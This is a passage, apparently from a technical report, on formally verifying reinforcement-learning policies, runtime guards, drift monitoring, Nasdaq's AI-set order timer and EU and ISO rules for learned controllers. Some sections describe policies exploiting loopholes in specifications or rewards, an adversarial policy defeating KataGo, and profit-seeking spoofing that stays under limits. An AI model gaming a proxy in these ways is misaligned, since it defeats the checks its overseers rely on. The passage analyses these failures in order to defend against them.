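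The probabilistic approach helps more on harder tasks. On Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task, PREMAP found 78.7% of the unsafe region in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds. The exact method couldn't handle networks of that size. But a map that omits a tenth of the unsafe inputs is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because the policy may still fail on the omitted inputs. Such a map is more useful for finding where to retrain the policy.

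### What current tools can verify

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

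An intentionally simple entry solved 1,551 problems by searching for counterexamples and then trying linear bounds without any splitting, so nearly half of the set was fairly easy. The 94% is also not the chance of success on a new policy, because the people who proposed the problems chose networks and time limits that suited a competition, and entrants could tune their tools. It does not measure progress since the previous year either, because the main track then had 16 sets of problems instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

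The networks vary enormously in size:

| Problem set | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilise a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Certify safety in nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

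The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because the size of the input region also matters. For cersyve, the tools must check every state the system could be in, while some VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof for such a small movement is of little use to a robot that drives around a room.

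Verifiers also have bugs. The competition organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can earn full points if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues included one problem set with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. In the long term, they want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

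Rounding is another source of error. In exact arithmetic, both halves of the cart's region had a lower bound of 0. In double-precision arithmetic, the bound for the second half is about $-6 \times 10^{-17}$, so a strict program would have to split again. A small tolerance could avoid this, but it changes the problem being solved. Earlier competitions allowed a tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers that were both acceptable, one for the original problem and one for the relaxed problem. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region.

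### Following the policy through time

A policy can pass a check at every decision and still crash, as in the drifting cart example, so the verifier also has to track how the environment's state changes. A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given step. The verifier starts from all permitted initial states, bounds the actions the policy could take there, bounds the states those actions could lead to, and repeats the process from those states.

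Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also bound the states that the system passes through between decisions. An arm that moves at 2 metres per second and decides ten times a second travels 20 centimetres between decisions, so it could hit something and be past it by the next check. If none of these sets of states contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe up to the last step checked, provided the bounds on the environment are correct.

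Errors in the bounds can build up quickly. Suppose a cart is at most 1 centimetre from the middle of an aisle, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t.$$

If a cart starts within 1 centimetre of the middle and the policy moves it halfway back at each step, its true offset halves every time. A verifier that bounds the position and the action separately gets a position within ±1 centimetre and an action within ±0.5 centimetres, so it bounds the next position by ±1.5 centimetres. This bound grows by half at every step and exceeds a 30-centimetre safety margin at step nine, when the real cart is within 0.02 millimetres of the middle.

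Keeping the link between position and action gives the correct bound of ±0.5 after one step. This range lies inside the starting range, so the cart can never leave it. Kresse and colleagues use the same test to certify a policy for unlimited time. They point out that failing to certify a policy doesn't show that it is unsafe. For general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can settle every case.

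### Writing requirements that involve time

Reachable sets suit requirements of the form "never enter this region". Other requirements concern the order of events, and *temporal logic* gives them an exact form. It adds operators such as $\Box$ (always) and $\Diamond$ (eventually) to "and", "not" and "implies". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give an example for an office robot:

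$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \;\wedge\; \Box\Diamond O_2 \;\wedge\; \Box(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \;\wedge\; \Diamond B.$$

The robot must keep returning to offices 1 and 2 forever, stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. *Signal temporal logic* adds measurements and deadlines, such as "within 60 seconds". It also gives a margin, which is how far a run is from breaking the rule. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its closest approach is 0.7 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres.

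To check a formula, a program translates it into an *automaton*, a state machine that tracks which parts of the formula the run has fulfilled. The program then explores every combination of an environment state and an automaton state. For "visit each of ten rooms at least once", the automaton needs a state for each set of rooms the robot could have visited so far, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. If the environment has a million states, there are about a billion combinations to explore.

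This exhaustive search needs a finite model of the environment that includes every possible transition. If the model also has the correct probability for each transition, a program can calculate the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. Other methods estimate that chance from sampled runs, with a stated confidence. They scale better but don't provide the certainty of a proof.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

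Some proofs avoid following every path by finding a quantity that the policy keeps within a limit. A *barrier function* $h$ gives each state a number and has to meet three conditions:

1. $h$ is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. $h$ is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where $h$ is at least 0, the policy leads only to states where $h$ is still at least 0.

Together, these conditions keep the system out of the unsafe states forever. For a car at distance $d$ from an obstacle, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, a suitable function is

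$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the obstacle, $h$ is 10. Full braking keeps it at 10, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and in a common form of the argument, the policy reduces it by at least a fixed fraction at each step. For the cart in the aisle, $V = x^2$ works because halving the offset cuts $V$ to a quarter. A barrier function would prove only that the cart stays within some limit, not that it returns to the middle.

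Engineers can derive such functions by hand for simple machines. For complicated ones, they train a second network to supply the function, and then have to verify that network too. The cersyve problems are of this kind and have at most six inputs.

All these proofs depend on the equations of motion. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop, and the certificate for 50 metres no longer holds. In the quadrotor problems, a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's physics replaces the real equations, so the proofs show only that the policy stabilises the imitation. Extending the result to the real quadrotor would require separate bounds on the imitation's error and on wind and other disturbances.

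### Runtime guards

A *runtime guard* checks each action before the policy takes it, and changes or replaces it if it would be unsafe. With the barrier function above, the guard predicts $h$ after the proposed action and applies full braking if $h$ would be negative. Suppose the car is 41 metres away at 20 metres per second, so $h = 1$. Coasting for a tenth of a second would bring the car 2 metres closer and lower $h$ to −1, so the guard brakes.

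The main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the guard, which may be a few lines of code, so the policy's network can be as large as they like. But the guard needs an accurate measurement of the current state, bounds on what each action will do, and a fallback action that is safe to take from every state the guard allows. If a sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres, the guard brakes 3 metres too late.

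A guard that blocks only the last unsafe action often acts too late. At 30 metres from the obstacle, the car hasn't hit anything, but no available action will stop it in time. Kresse and colleagues therefore search backwards from the predicted failure until they find a step where a different action leads to a safe continuation. Their method then changes the policy only in situations that need a different action. Retraining could also fix the failure but might change the policy's behaviour anywhere. The method repaired unsafe policies in three simulated control tasks.

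They used policies that assign a single fixed action to each cell of a grid of states, which makes the bounds much easier to calculate. Marzari and colleagues note that some guards with formal guarantees have so far worked mainly in small environments with a limited number of separate states.

A guard can also make a policy worse at its task. If it blocks every action that risks a collision, a car may never enter a busy roundabout. A guard that is active only after training may also push the policy into situations that did not occur during training.

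The methods differ in what they need to know about the environment:

| Method | Result if it succeeds | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Single-decision check | No unsafe output in the region | None about the dynamics, but the region must contain the real inputs |
| Reachable sets | No unsafe state up to a given step, or ever | Bounds on every possible next state |
| Temporal logic | Every modelled run satisfies the formula | A model of all transitions, with probabilities if the result is a probability |
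| Barrier function | No unsafe state, ever | Bounds on next states throughout the safe set |
| Lyapunov function | The system settles at a target | Bounds on next states throughout a region around the target |
| Runtime guard | No unsafe action takes effect | Bounds on the effect of each action, the current state and a safe fallback |

### Memory, transformers and several agents

A policy with memory can react differently to the same observation, so a verifier has to consider what the policy might remember. Suppose one number in a robot's memory rises after a red light and another rises after a green light, but the two are never high together. A verifier that bounds each number separately includes this impossible combination and may wrongly report that the robot drives into traffic. Marzari and colleagues regard this as a central open problem, because no general method can tell which memories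 a real history could produce. Dividing the memory into a finite number of cells doesn't scale well, since 20 numbers with ten ranges each give $10^{20}$ cells.

Transformers are harder still to verify. They multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use a smooth function called softmax, so the case-by-case method for ReLU units doesn't apply. Their input may also be a history of any length. The people who proposed the ViT problems cut the networks down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The smaller RoboReward model, which scores robot videos, has over 50,000 times as many parameters as these networks.

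The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with 1,000 states each have $10^{30}$ combinations. If the requirement applies to each agent separately, such as a speed limit, engineers can check the policies one at a time. Separate checks aren't enough for a requirement about the group, because two robots may each follow a sound rule for entering a narrow aisle and still block each other in the middle. Similarly, Dou and colleagues' trading agents kept profits high through their responses to each other, which a check of one agent's orders could not reveal.

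When a policy faces opponents, the proof has to cover everything they might do. An adversarial policy like the one that beat KataGo would then be a counterexample that the verifier should find, but covering every possible opponent makes the calculation far larger.

### A property can be wrong too

A proof covers only the specified property and the modelled environment. The current obstacles listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale, available languages that can express only some properties of networks, and the difficulty of producing a correct and useful model of the environment.

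Suppose the warehouse's engineers want to prove that their robot stores parcels, and they write

$$\Box(\text{picked from conveyor} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,60]}\ \text{on rack}).$$

A designer might try to prove that whenever the robot takes a parcel from the conveyor, the parcel is on the rack within 60 seconds. The shuffling robot satisfies this property because it never takes anything from the conveyor. It would fail a better version that counts the 60 seconds from when a parcel arrives. But a robot that throws parcels onto the rack might satisfy that version, and so might one that takes each parcel off the rack a minute later.

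Safety properties have a similar weakness. A robot that never moves satisfies "never hit anyone", so engineers need to pair such a property with one that requires progress.

A property is still easier to get right than a reward in one respect. It only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour on one point, whereas a reward has to weigh every goal against every other. The property "never come within 0.5 metres of a person" can be correct and useful even though it leaves out everything else a robot should do.

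A loophole in a property is also less dangerous if the policy was trained without that property, because the policy would then satisfy it through the loophole only by accident. But if engineers retrain the policy until the verifier accepts it, or add the property to the reward, the property becomes part of the proxy and training can exploit the loophole. Keeping some properties out of training and using them only for the final check would reduce this risk.

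### Useful properties for a game, a robot and a trader

Games have the most exact environment models, because the program that runs the game is the model. For CoastRunners, the property "finish the course within five minutes" is easy to write and would have excluded the circling boat. If a game has no randomness, one run checks such a property for a single starting position. For Go, one can even write the true objective exactly, as "win against every opponent", but a proof would be hard to compute because the game has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. A narrower property, such as "recognise when a ring of stones is about to be captured", would be more manageable, but nobody thought to write it until the attack had been found.

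For a robot, limits on speed, force, joint angles and distance are useful and easy to state using physical measurements. They are much harder to state using camera images, because no formula defines which images contain a person. A proof about the policy's control network may therefore assume that a separate vision system detects people correctly. For the drawer task, "open the middle drawer by 54 millimetres and leave the others alone" is a precise property of the simulator's record. Proving it would require bounds on how the gripper, handle and drawers behave in contact, which simulators often model least accurately.

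Most of what can be proved about a trading program concerns its own orders. "Never order more than 1,000 shares" and "never hold more than $1 million of one stock" don't depend on how the market moves, as long as the program accurately counts its holdings and unfilled orders. A guard written in ordinary code can enforce both limits, and the law requires some trading firms to have limits of this kind. Some other useful properties compare two situations, such as "with less cash and everything else equal, never place a larger order". The 2026 competition introduced a format that can express such comparisons by applying the same network to two inputs.

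Guarantees about profit and loss are much weaker, because nobody has reliable bounds on the next price. Suppose a policy holds $1 million of a stock and always sells after a 2% fall. This limits the loss to $20,000 only if the stock can be sold at that price. If bad news arrives overnight and the stock opens 10% lower, the policy loses $100,000 even though it followed its rule exactly. If the model allowed for every possible fall, it would be impossible to prove a profit.

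Spoofing is difficult for a different reason: the intention to cancel an order doesn't appear in the order itself. A firm could instead prove that its policy never cancels more than a set share of its orders. But honest traders also cancel many orders as prices change, and a spoofer could stay under the limit by adding small orders that it allows to fill. The limit would be a proxy for honest trading, and training a policy for profit under that limit would reward any profitable spoofing that stays within it.

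## Policies in use and the rules they must meet

Operators publish little about how deep reinforcement learning performs in use. In games, players of Gran Turismo 7 have been able to race against GT Sophy since 2023, and Go players have used KataGo since 2019. The best-documented case in finance is a policy that controls a timer on the Nasdaq stock exchange. US exchanges must publish changes to their rules, so outsiders can see what the policy controls and what Nasdaq promised.

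### A timer set by a policy

Nasdaq's Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order that trades halfway between the best bid and the best offer in the US market. It can trade only after a short wait called the *holding period*, which protects patient investors from trading just before the price moves against them. A longer wait gives more protection but makes the investor more likely to miss a trade. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

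In the newer version, Dynamic M-ELO, a policy chooses the holding period for each stock. The details come from *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order approving it on 7 September 2023. Every 30 seconds, the policy receives 142 kinds of market data, then keeps the holding period the same or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and must stay between 0.25 and 2.5. For the 6,257 stocks that M-ELO covered in early 2022, this comes to about 4.9 million decisions a day.

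A fixed rule overrides the policy when a stock's price becomes unusually unstable and raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least three-quarters of a second. The policy could not react that fast because it needs three decisions to get from 1.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, and a minute passes between the first and the third.

Nasdaq trained the policy, a variant of the deep Q-network, in a simulation built from data for the first quarter of 2022. Training used 380 stocks, which made up about 67% of M-ELO volume. The reward favoured a higher *fill rate*, the proportion of ordered shares that are traded, and lower *mark-outs*, which measure how far the price moves against an investor after a trade.

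In simulation, fill rates were 20.3% higher and mark-outs 11.4% lower than with the fixed 10-millisecond wait. Nasdaq (2023) advertised an average combined improvement of over 30%, which is the sum of the two figures. Fill rates 40% higher with mark-outs 8% worse would also add up to more than 30%, so the combined figure doesn't show that both measures improved.

### What the SEC relied on

The SEC acknowledged that the model's complete details are "for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible", and that predicting a particular holding period would be immensely difficult. It gave more weight to the fixed limits. The normal range contains only ten values, so a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it, but this can't show that the policy picks a good value within the range.

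Nasdaq said it would retrain the policy every week while the market was closed. It needs new approval to change the inputs, the range, the step sizes, the timing of decisions or the override, but not to change the network's weights. Nasdaq also promised to discard any retrained version that did worse on the two objectives, to keep a copy of every version for the SEC, and to warn traders if it expected fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10% or more.

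One commenter objected that, after retraining, the same order could get a different wait in the same market conditions. In the commenter's view, the exchange would then be exercising discretion over customers' orders, as a broker does. The SEC replied that the procedure is fixed before each trading day and that the program can't depart from it. That answers the legal objection, but a trader who has learned how the policy behaves this week still can't be sure how it will behave next week.

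The same commenter asked whether some firms would gain at others' expense. Nasdaq first simulated results for the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity, and all of them did better. After a further objection, it simulated results for the remaining firms, whose fill rates were the same or better.

Nasdaq also argued that a policy with 142 inputs would be hard to manipulate. KataGo's defeat is a reason to doubt that complexity protects a policy, and the SEC's order describes no attempt to train an adversary against Nasdaq's. A better argument is that an attacker would have little to gain, since M-ELO accounted for about 0.12% of the value of US stock trading in July 2023.

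### Conflicting results after the launch

Nasdaq finished rolling out Dynamic M-ELO in the second quarter of 2024. That July, its chief executive, Adena Friedman, told investors that volume had increased by 20% and fill rates had improved by 20% (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*).

Nasdaq's monthly statistics, as a critic of the order type compared them, pointed the other way. March 2024 was the last full month with the fixed wait, and May was the month in which the rollout ended. Fill rates fell in all seven categories of order size, including these three:

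| Shares in the order | March 2024 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| More than 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

Both accounts could be true, because the overall fill rate depends on the mix of orders. If half of all orders in March were in the smallest category and half in the largest, the average fill rate would be about 48.5%. If the smallest category made up 70% of orders in May, the average would rise to 59.1%, a gain of 22%, even though the fill rate fell in both categories. The public figures don't show whether anything like this happened. Friedman may also have compared different months.

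Mark-outs got worse in six of eight trade-size categories and improved in one. But the changes were only 0.1 or 0.2, and Nasdaq rounds the figures to one decimal place, so rounding could account for much of them.

Neither comparison isolates the policy's effect, because the market also changed between March and May. Nasdaq could have measured that effect by leaving some randomly chosen stocks on the 10-millisecond wait for a few months. The SEC's list of letters about the proposal runs to January 2025 and includes none from Nasdaq after September 2023, so Nasdaq did not answer the critic there.

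A limit in code constrains the policy, but the operator can still change the system around it. During the rollout, Nasdaq told traders that some stocks might return to the 10-millisecond wait in the second half of May if they had a stock-market debut or a corporate action, such as a share split. The approved rule allowed waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, or 12 milliseconds, but not 10.

### Cars that smooth traffic

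On a busy motorway, one driver's braking can grow into a wave of stopping and starting that travels back through the traffic. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken the wave behind it. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained policies to do this in a one-lane simulation that replays recorded drives from the I-24 motorway in Tennessee. When a policy controlled 4% of vehicles, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many such waves.

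Replaying recorded traffic is less of a problem than replaying recorded prices, because a car mainly affects the vehicles behind it, and the simulation can model those. The main exception is when a driver changes lanes into the gap ahead of the controlled car. Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to the simulation and found that the controllers still worked.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports measurements of a hand-designed controller on the same motorway. A Toyota RAV4 using the controller drove through rush-hour traffic near Nashville while 276 roadside cameras recorded the vehicles around it. The variance of speed fell by around 50% up to 600 metres behind the car, so the typical deviation from the average speed fell by about 29%.

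The road test is good evidence that a single car can calm real traffic, but not that a learned policy does it better than a hand-designed controller. It also doesn't confirm the 15% fuel saving, because it measured speed rather than fuel use. A direct comparison would alternate the two on the same stretch of road at similar times of day and measure both speed and fuel use.

### Signals and alarms

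Once a policy is in use, its operator can watch four kinds of signal for distribution shift. When a warehouse switches from cardboard boxes to plastic bags, for example, the robot's camera images change first, and a program can compare them with the training images. The robot's actions change next, as it keeps repeating the same grip. The results of those actions also stop matching the simulator's predictions. Finally, a runtime guard may have to step in more often.

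A change in the inputs gives the earliest warning but also the most false alarms. For example, new lighting alters every camera image but may not affect the robot's work. Prediction errors are more specific, because they show that the environment no longer responds as it did in training.

For any of these signals, the operator has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Suppose a signal varies around its normal average with a standard deviation of 1, and the switch to bags raises the average by 2. A fleet of 100 robots checks the signal once an hour, which makes 2,400 checks a day. If the readings follow a normal distribution and each hour is independent, the threshold has these effects:

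| Alarm threshold | False alarms in the fleet | Average time to notice the bags at one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 a day | 2 hours |
| 3 | 3 a day | 6 hours |
| 4 | 1 every 13 days | 44 hours |

With 55 false alarms a day, staff would soon ignore them. With the highest threshold, a robot would fumble bags for nearly two days before an alarm went off. Averaging the signal over 16 hours is a better compromise. The standard deviation of the average is 0.25, so a threshold of 1 would cause about one false alarm in seven months across the fleet and would almost never miss a full 16-hour block with bags. However, this method is too slow for a fault that could injure someone in seconds, and averaging helps less if neighbouring hours tend to have similar errors.

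Dynamic M-ELO's override uses a threshold of this kind. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system measures how far the midpoint has moved in the past three seconds. It sets each stock's threshold so that about 1% of the previous trading day, or just under four minutes of 6.5 hours, would have counted as unstable. In the SEC's example, a 5-cent move sets off the override for a stock with a 3-cent threshold.

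A threshold based on the previous day's trading adapts to each stock without manual work, but it can miss a slow change. If a stock's typical movements grow by 5% a day, they double in about two weeks, but the threshold rises with them, one day behind. After a turbulent day, equally turbulent trading counts as normal. Also comparing the signal with a fixed reference period would reveal the trend.

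Profit and task success alone are poor indicators of a fault. Robometer's policies opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often, and a trading policy that sells insurance against crashes earns steady profits until a crash comes. Profit is also too noisy to give a quick warning. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 44% of weeks, so a losing week is hardly any evidence of a fault. The number of cancelled orders, the largest position held and the share of orders that hit a limit can show a change in behaviour within a day.

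### European rules for trading algorithms

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published on 26 February 2026, explains how national supervisors should apply existing law to trading programs. That law is binding, unlike the briefing, and consists chiefly of MiFID II (the EU's main law on investment services) and a set of technical rules called RTS 6.

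ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program decides any part of an order beyond where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves each order before it goes out. Almost any trading policy trained by reinforcement learning would therefore fall under the rules for algorithmic trading, including one that only splits a large order into smaller ones. A policy that only suggests trades to a person would not, as long as no algorithm executes the person's orders.

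Algorithms must be "testable and controllable". A firm must test each one before use and after every *material change*, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. The firm must also approve, record and timestamp each material change. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting.

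The definition of a material change is stricter than the list, under which a firm need only consider testing a retrained policy. Nearly any change in weights may alter a policy's behaviour, so under the definition most retraining would be a material change and require a test. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the definition as broad and advises firms to assess the combined effect of successive changes. A cautious firm would treat every retraining as material unless it could show otherwise.

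RTS 6 also requires firms to test that their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. A firm whose busiest day had 4 million messages must show that it can handle 8 million. The test checks whether the system keeps running, but not whether the policy makes sensible decisions under stress. The required capacity can fall after six calm months, because earlier peaks no longer count.

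### A policy retrained every week

Suppose a firm retrains its trading policy every week. It freezes the new weights on Friday evening and must decide before Monday whether to use them. It can replay difficult past trading days, check that every order stays within the limits, and compare the new version's orders with the old version's in the same situations. It can automate all these checks, so a weekly test is practical.

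A trading firm can do little in one week to show that a new version of its policy is more profitable. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one week of returns has a standard error of about 7, so nearly any difference between two versions could be luck. The firm can test on a longer period of past prices, but if it picks the better of two versions 52 times a year on much the same data, it will increasingly select versions that happen to suit that data.

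Nasdaq's promise to deploy only improved versions has a similar weakness. If each retrained version is only as good as the one before it and the comparison is noisy, it will look better about half the time, so about 26 useless updates a year would pass. If each is worse by half of the comparison's standard error, about 16 a year would still pass.

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change. For example, a firm might retrain its policy every week, with each retraining making the average order 2% larger, and require a full review only when a new version differs from the previous week's by more than 10%. It would never carry out a review, even though the average order would be 2.8 times as large after a year. If the firm instead compared each version with the last fully reviewed one, the change would exceed 10% in the fifth week.

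Nasdaq's 10% alerts could miss such a drift if they compare each version only with the one before it. If fill rates fell by 3% a week, they would be down 26% after ten weeks without triggering an alert. The rule against deploying worse versions might not prevent this, because a gain in mark-outs could outweigh the loss in fill rates.

Retraining also limits what a firm can learn from a policy's record in use. If a policy sends 100,000 independent orders in a week without an erroneous one, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the error rate, but only for that week's version. Older results are still relevant if the two versions behave almost identically, but the firm has to show that they do. Retraining monthly would provide four times as much evidence about each version, but the policy would adapt more slowly to changes in the market.

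### Limits on every order

RTS 6 requires firms, however small, to check all orders before they reach an exchange. The checks limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person intervening.

After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national supervisors reviewed these checks. Most firms had them, but practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA now distinguishes *hard blocks* from *soft blocks*. Hard blocks are mandatory, and a trader can't override them, nor can a trading desk switch them off by itself. Soft blocks warn the trader at a lower threshold.

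When a trading program splits an order into smaller ones, ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each part and the running total, because checking the parts one at a time isn't enough. For example, a program may divide a €5 million order into 100 orders of €50,000 each. If a fault makes it send the whole series twice, every small order still passes a €100,000 limit, but the firm buys €10 million of stock.

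A firm can set these limits without understanding the policy's network, but it needs some idea of what the policy might do. ESMA names reinforcement learning among the technologies whose risks firms should consider when they set the limits. It also expects them to record how often each limit is triggered. If a limit that used to block one order a month starts blocking ten a day, the policy or the market has changed.

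The trader in charge and risk staff independent of that trader must both monitor trading as it happens. They may cancel orders, stop one algorithm or withdraw from the market.

These limits alone would not catch spoofing, because false orders can be small, well priced and infrequent enough to pass all five checks. Firms therefore need separate surveillance for market abuse, which has the weaknesses that Byrd's recogniser showed.

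The EU's AI Act adds little for most trading policies at present. It imposes strict duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and ESMA notes that algorithmic trading isn't among them, although the list is reviewed every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to tell them they are dealing with AI. Existing trading law requires more. ESMA wants firms to cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment required by RTS 6, and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm using a deep network can usually describe which inputs tend to matter and how the policy responded in tests, but not fully explain why the policy placed a particular order.

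### Robots, vehicles and aircraft

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to carry out a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

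The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. A policy that engineers trained beforehand and then froze is a harder case, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. The independent assessment covers only safety functions, so if a learned policy moves the parcels while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm near people, the policy would probably fall outside that requirement.

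ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025 and relies on dedicated safety functions such as protective stops. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades these functions by reliability. A function at "performance level d", a common grade for robots, must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Engineers show this by calculating the figure instead of running a robot for three million hours. They use the known failure rates of relays, sensors and other parts, and how many of them would have to fail together. The calculation doesn't work for a policy, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates and its errors come from what it learned, not from wear. That is a strong practical reason to keep safety functions separate from the policy.

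For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a system misjudges an unusual situation. A car that drives badly because of a misspecified reward falls under ISO 21448, since it is doing what it was trained to do. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this target, using only driving data, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. That would take a fleet of 10,000 cars about four months of driving around the clock. The regulation therefore combines tests on tracks and roads with audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles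 in service.

Aviation authorities have made less progress on reinforcement learning. EASA's first proposal on AI, from November 2025, leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension, so an applicant whose flight controller was trained this way has no EASA guidance written for that method. Extending the existing guidance won't be simple, because much of it concerns whether the training data are complete and representative, while a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data, which change as the policy changes.

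### Evidence the rules accept

| Rule or decision | Main evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SEC approval of Dynamic M-ELO | Simulation, fixed limits, disclosure | Performance in the live market |
| EU rules for trading | Tests, capacity checks, hard blocks | Behaviour in a new kind of market |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Independent assessment of learned safety functions | How well a policy does tasks unrelated to safety |
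| EU rules for automated vehicles | Tests, audits, reports from service | The death rate before large-scale use |
| EASA's first AI proposal | None yet for reinforcement learning | How EASA will judge a learned policy |

Most of this evidence concerns the controls around a policy, which are far easier to verify than the policy itself.

Regulators rarely ask for mathematical proofs, but a firm could still provide one for a small network with a few numerical inputs. It could prove, for example, that a larger existing position never leads to a larger new purchase, and rerun the proof automatically after each retraining. ESMA's demand for testable algorithms doesn't require such a proof, but nothing in the briefing prevents a supervisor from accepting one as part of a firm's evidence.

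The rules are weakest when the reward is the wrong proxy for the true objective. A hard block stops an oversized order but lets through a reasonable-looking one that serves the wrong goal. None of the rules in the table requires developers to measure the true objective separately from the reward, although that is the most direct way to find reward hacking.

### Failure rates that nobody can calculate

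A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of use, such as hours, trips or orders. Both figures are secret for most learned policies. Suppose the public knows of four accidents with a type of warehouse robot. If the robots have worked a million hours and every accident became public, the rate is four per million hours. If they have worked 200,000 hours and only one accident in ten became public, the rate is 200 per million hours, 50 times as high.

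In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports don't include the distance driven, so a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars on the road. They also don't identify which parts of the software, if any, were trained by reinforcement learning.

In trading, supervisors see more than the public does. The SEC can ask Nasdaq for every past version of its policy, and ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits block an order. Those counts would be especially useful to researchers because blocked orders are near misses, which are far more common than disasters. But firms don't have to publish them, and a detailed record could help competitors copy a strategy or attackers exploit it. Supervisors could instead publish totals for groups of firms, alongside the number of orders sent,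 without identifying any firm's strategy.

Companies also choose which deployments to announce. A policy that failed in a private trial and never went into service leaves no public record, so the known cases probably look better than the rest. A backtest has the same bias when it includes only companies that survived.
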